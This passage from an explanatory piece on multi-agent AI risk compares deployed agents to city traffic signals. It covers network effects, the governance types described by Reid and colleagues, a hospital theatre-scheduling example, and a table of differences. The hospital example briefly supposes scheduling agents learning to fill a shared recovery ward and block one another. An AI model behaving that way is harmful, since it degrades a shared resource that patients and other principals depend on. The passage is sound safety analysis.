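Unknown links also make failures hard to predict. Hammond and colleagues list *network effects* among seven risk factors for groups of advanced agents, because a small change in which agents are connected can greatly alter how the whole group behaves. After a failure, investigators may be unable to attribute it to any one agent. Reid and colleagues therefore treat reliable identities and shared logs as the foundation for other safeguards. These records would give developers something like a traffic engineer's map, but only for the agents and channels they cover.

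### Deployments that resemble signals

Reid and colleagues sort AI agent deployments by who governs them. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules. In *open environments*, agents interact with unfamiliar parties and there is no central authority. Singular governance resembles one city's signals, and federated governance resembles a regional programme such as Operation Green Light. Road networks have no real counterpart to open environments.

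Suppose a hospital runs one scheduling agent for each of its operating theatres. The hospital owns all of them, sets their goals and can test them together before use. Each agent can only book, move or cancel operations. A delay in one theatre sends patients late to the recovery ward, much as one junction's green sends a platoon to the next. If the agents can monitor how full the ward is, they might learn to stagger their operations without exchanging messages. If they instead learn to fill the ward and block one another, the hospital can add a penalty for the ward's queue to their rewards.

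Even with a common owner, the resemblance depends on what the agents are for. If the hospital instead gave every surgeon a personal assistant that tried to get that surgeon the best theatre hours, the assistants would compete for those hours as cars compete for road space. The table lists the five differences and what each one weakens.

| Signals in one city | Many deployed AI agents | What the difference weakens |
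|---|---|---|
| Allocate road space to others | Use up the shared resource themselves | The match between an agent's own reward and the common result |
| One owner sets all the rewards | Separate and sometimes competing owners | Cooperation built in through shared or neighbourhood rewards |
| Keep or change a phase, within limits that hardware enforces | Send messages, open new channels, change the shared system | Coordination through a simple physical link, though agreements become possible |
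| Fixed neighbours and rare changes | Arrivals, departures and frequent updates | Mutual adaptation through learning side by side |
| Known links that engineers can measure and simulate | Links that are often unknown | The designer's ability to reward, test and correct effects on others |
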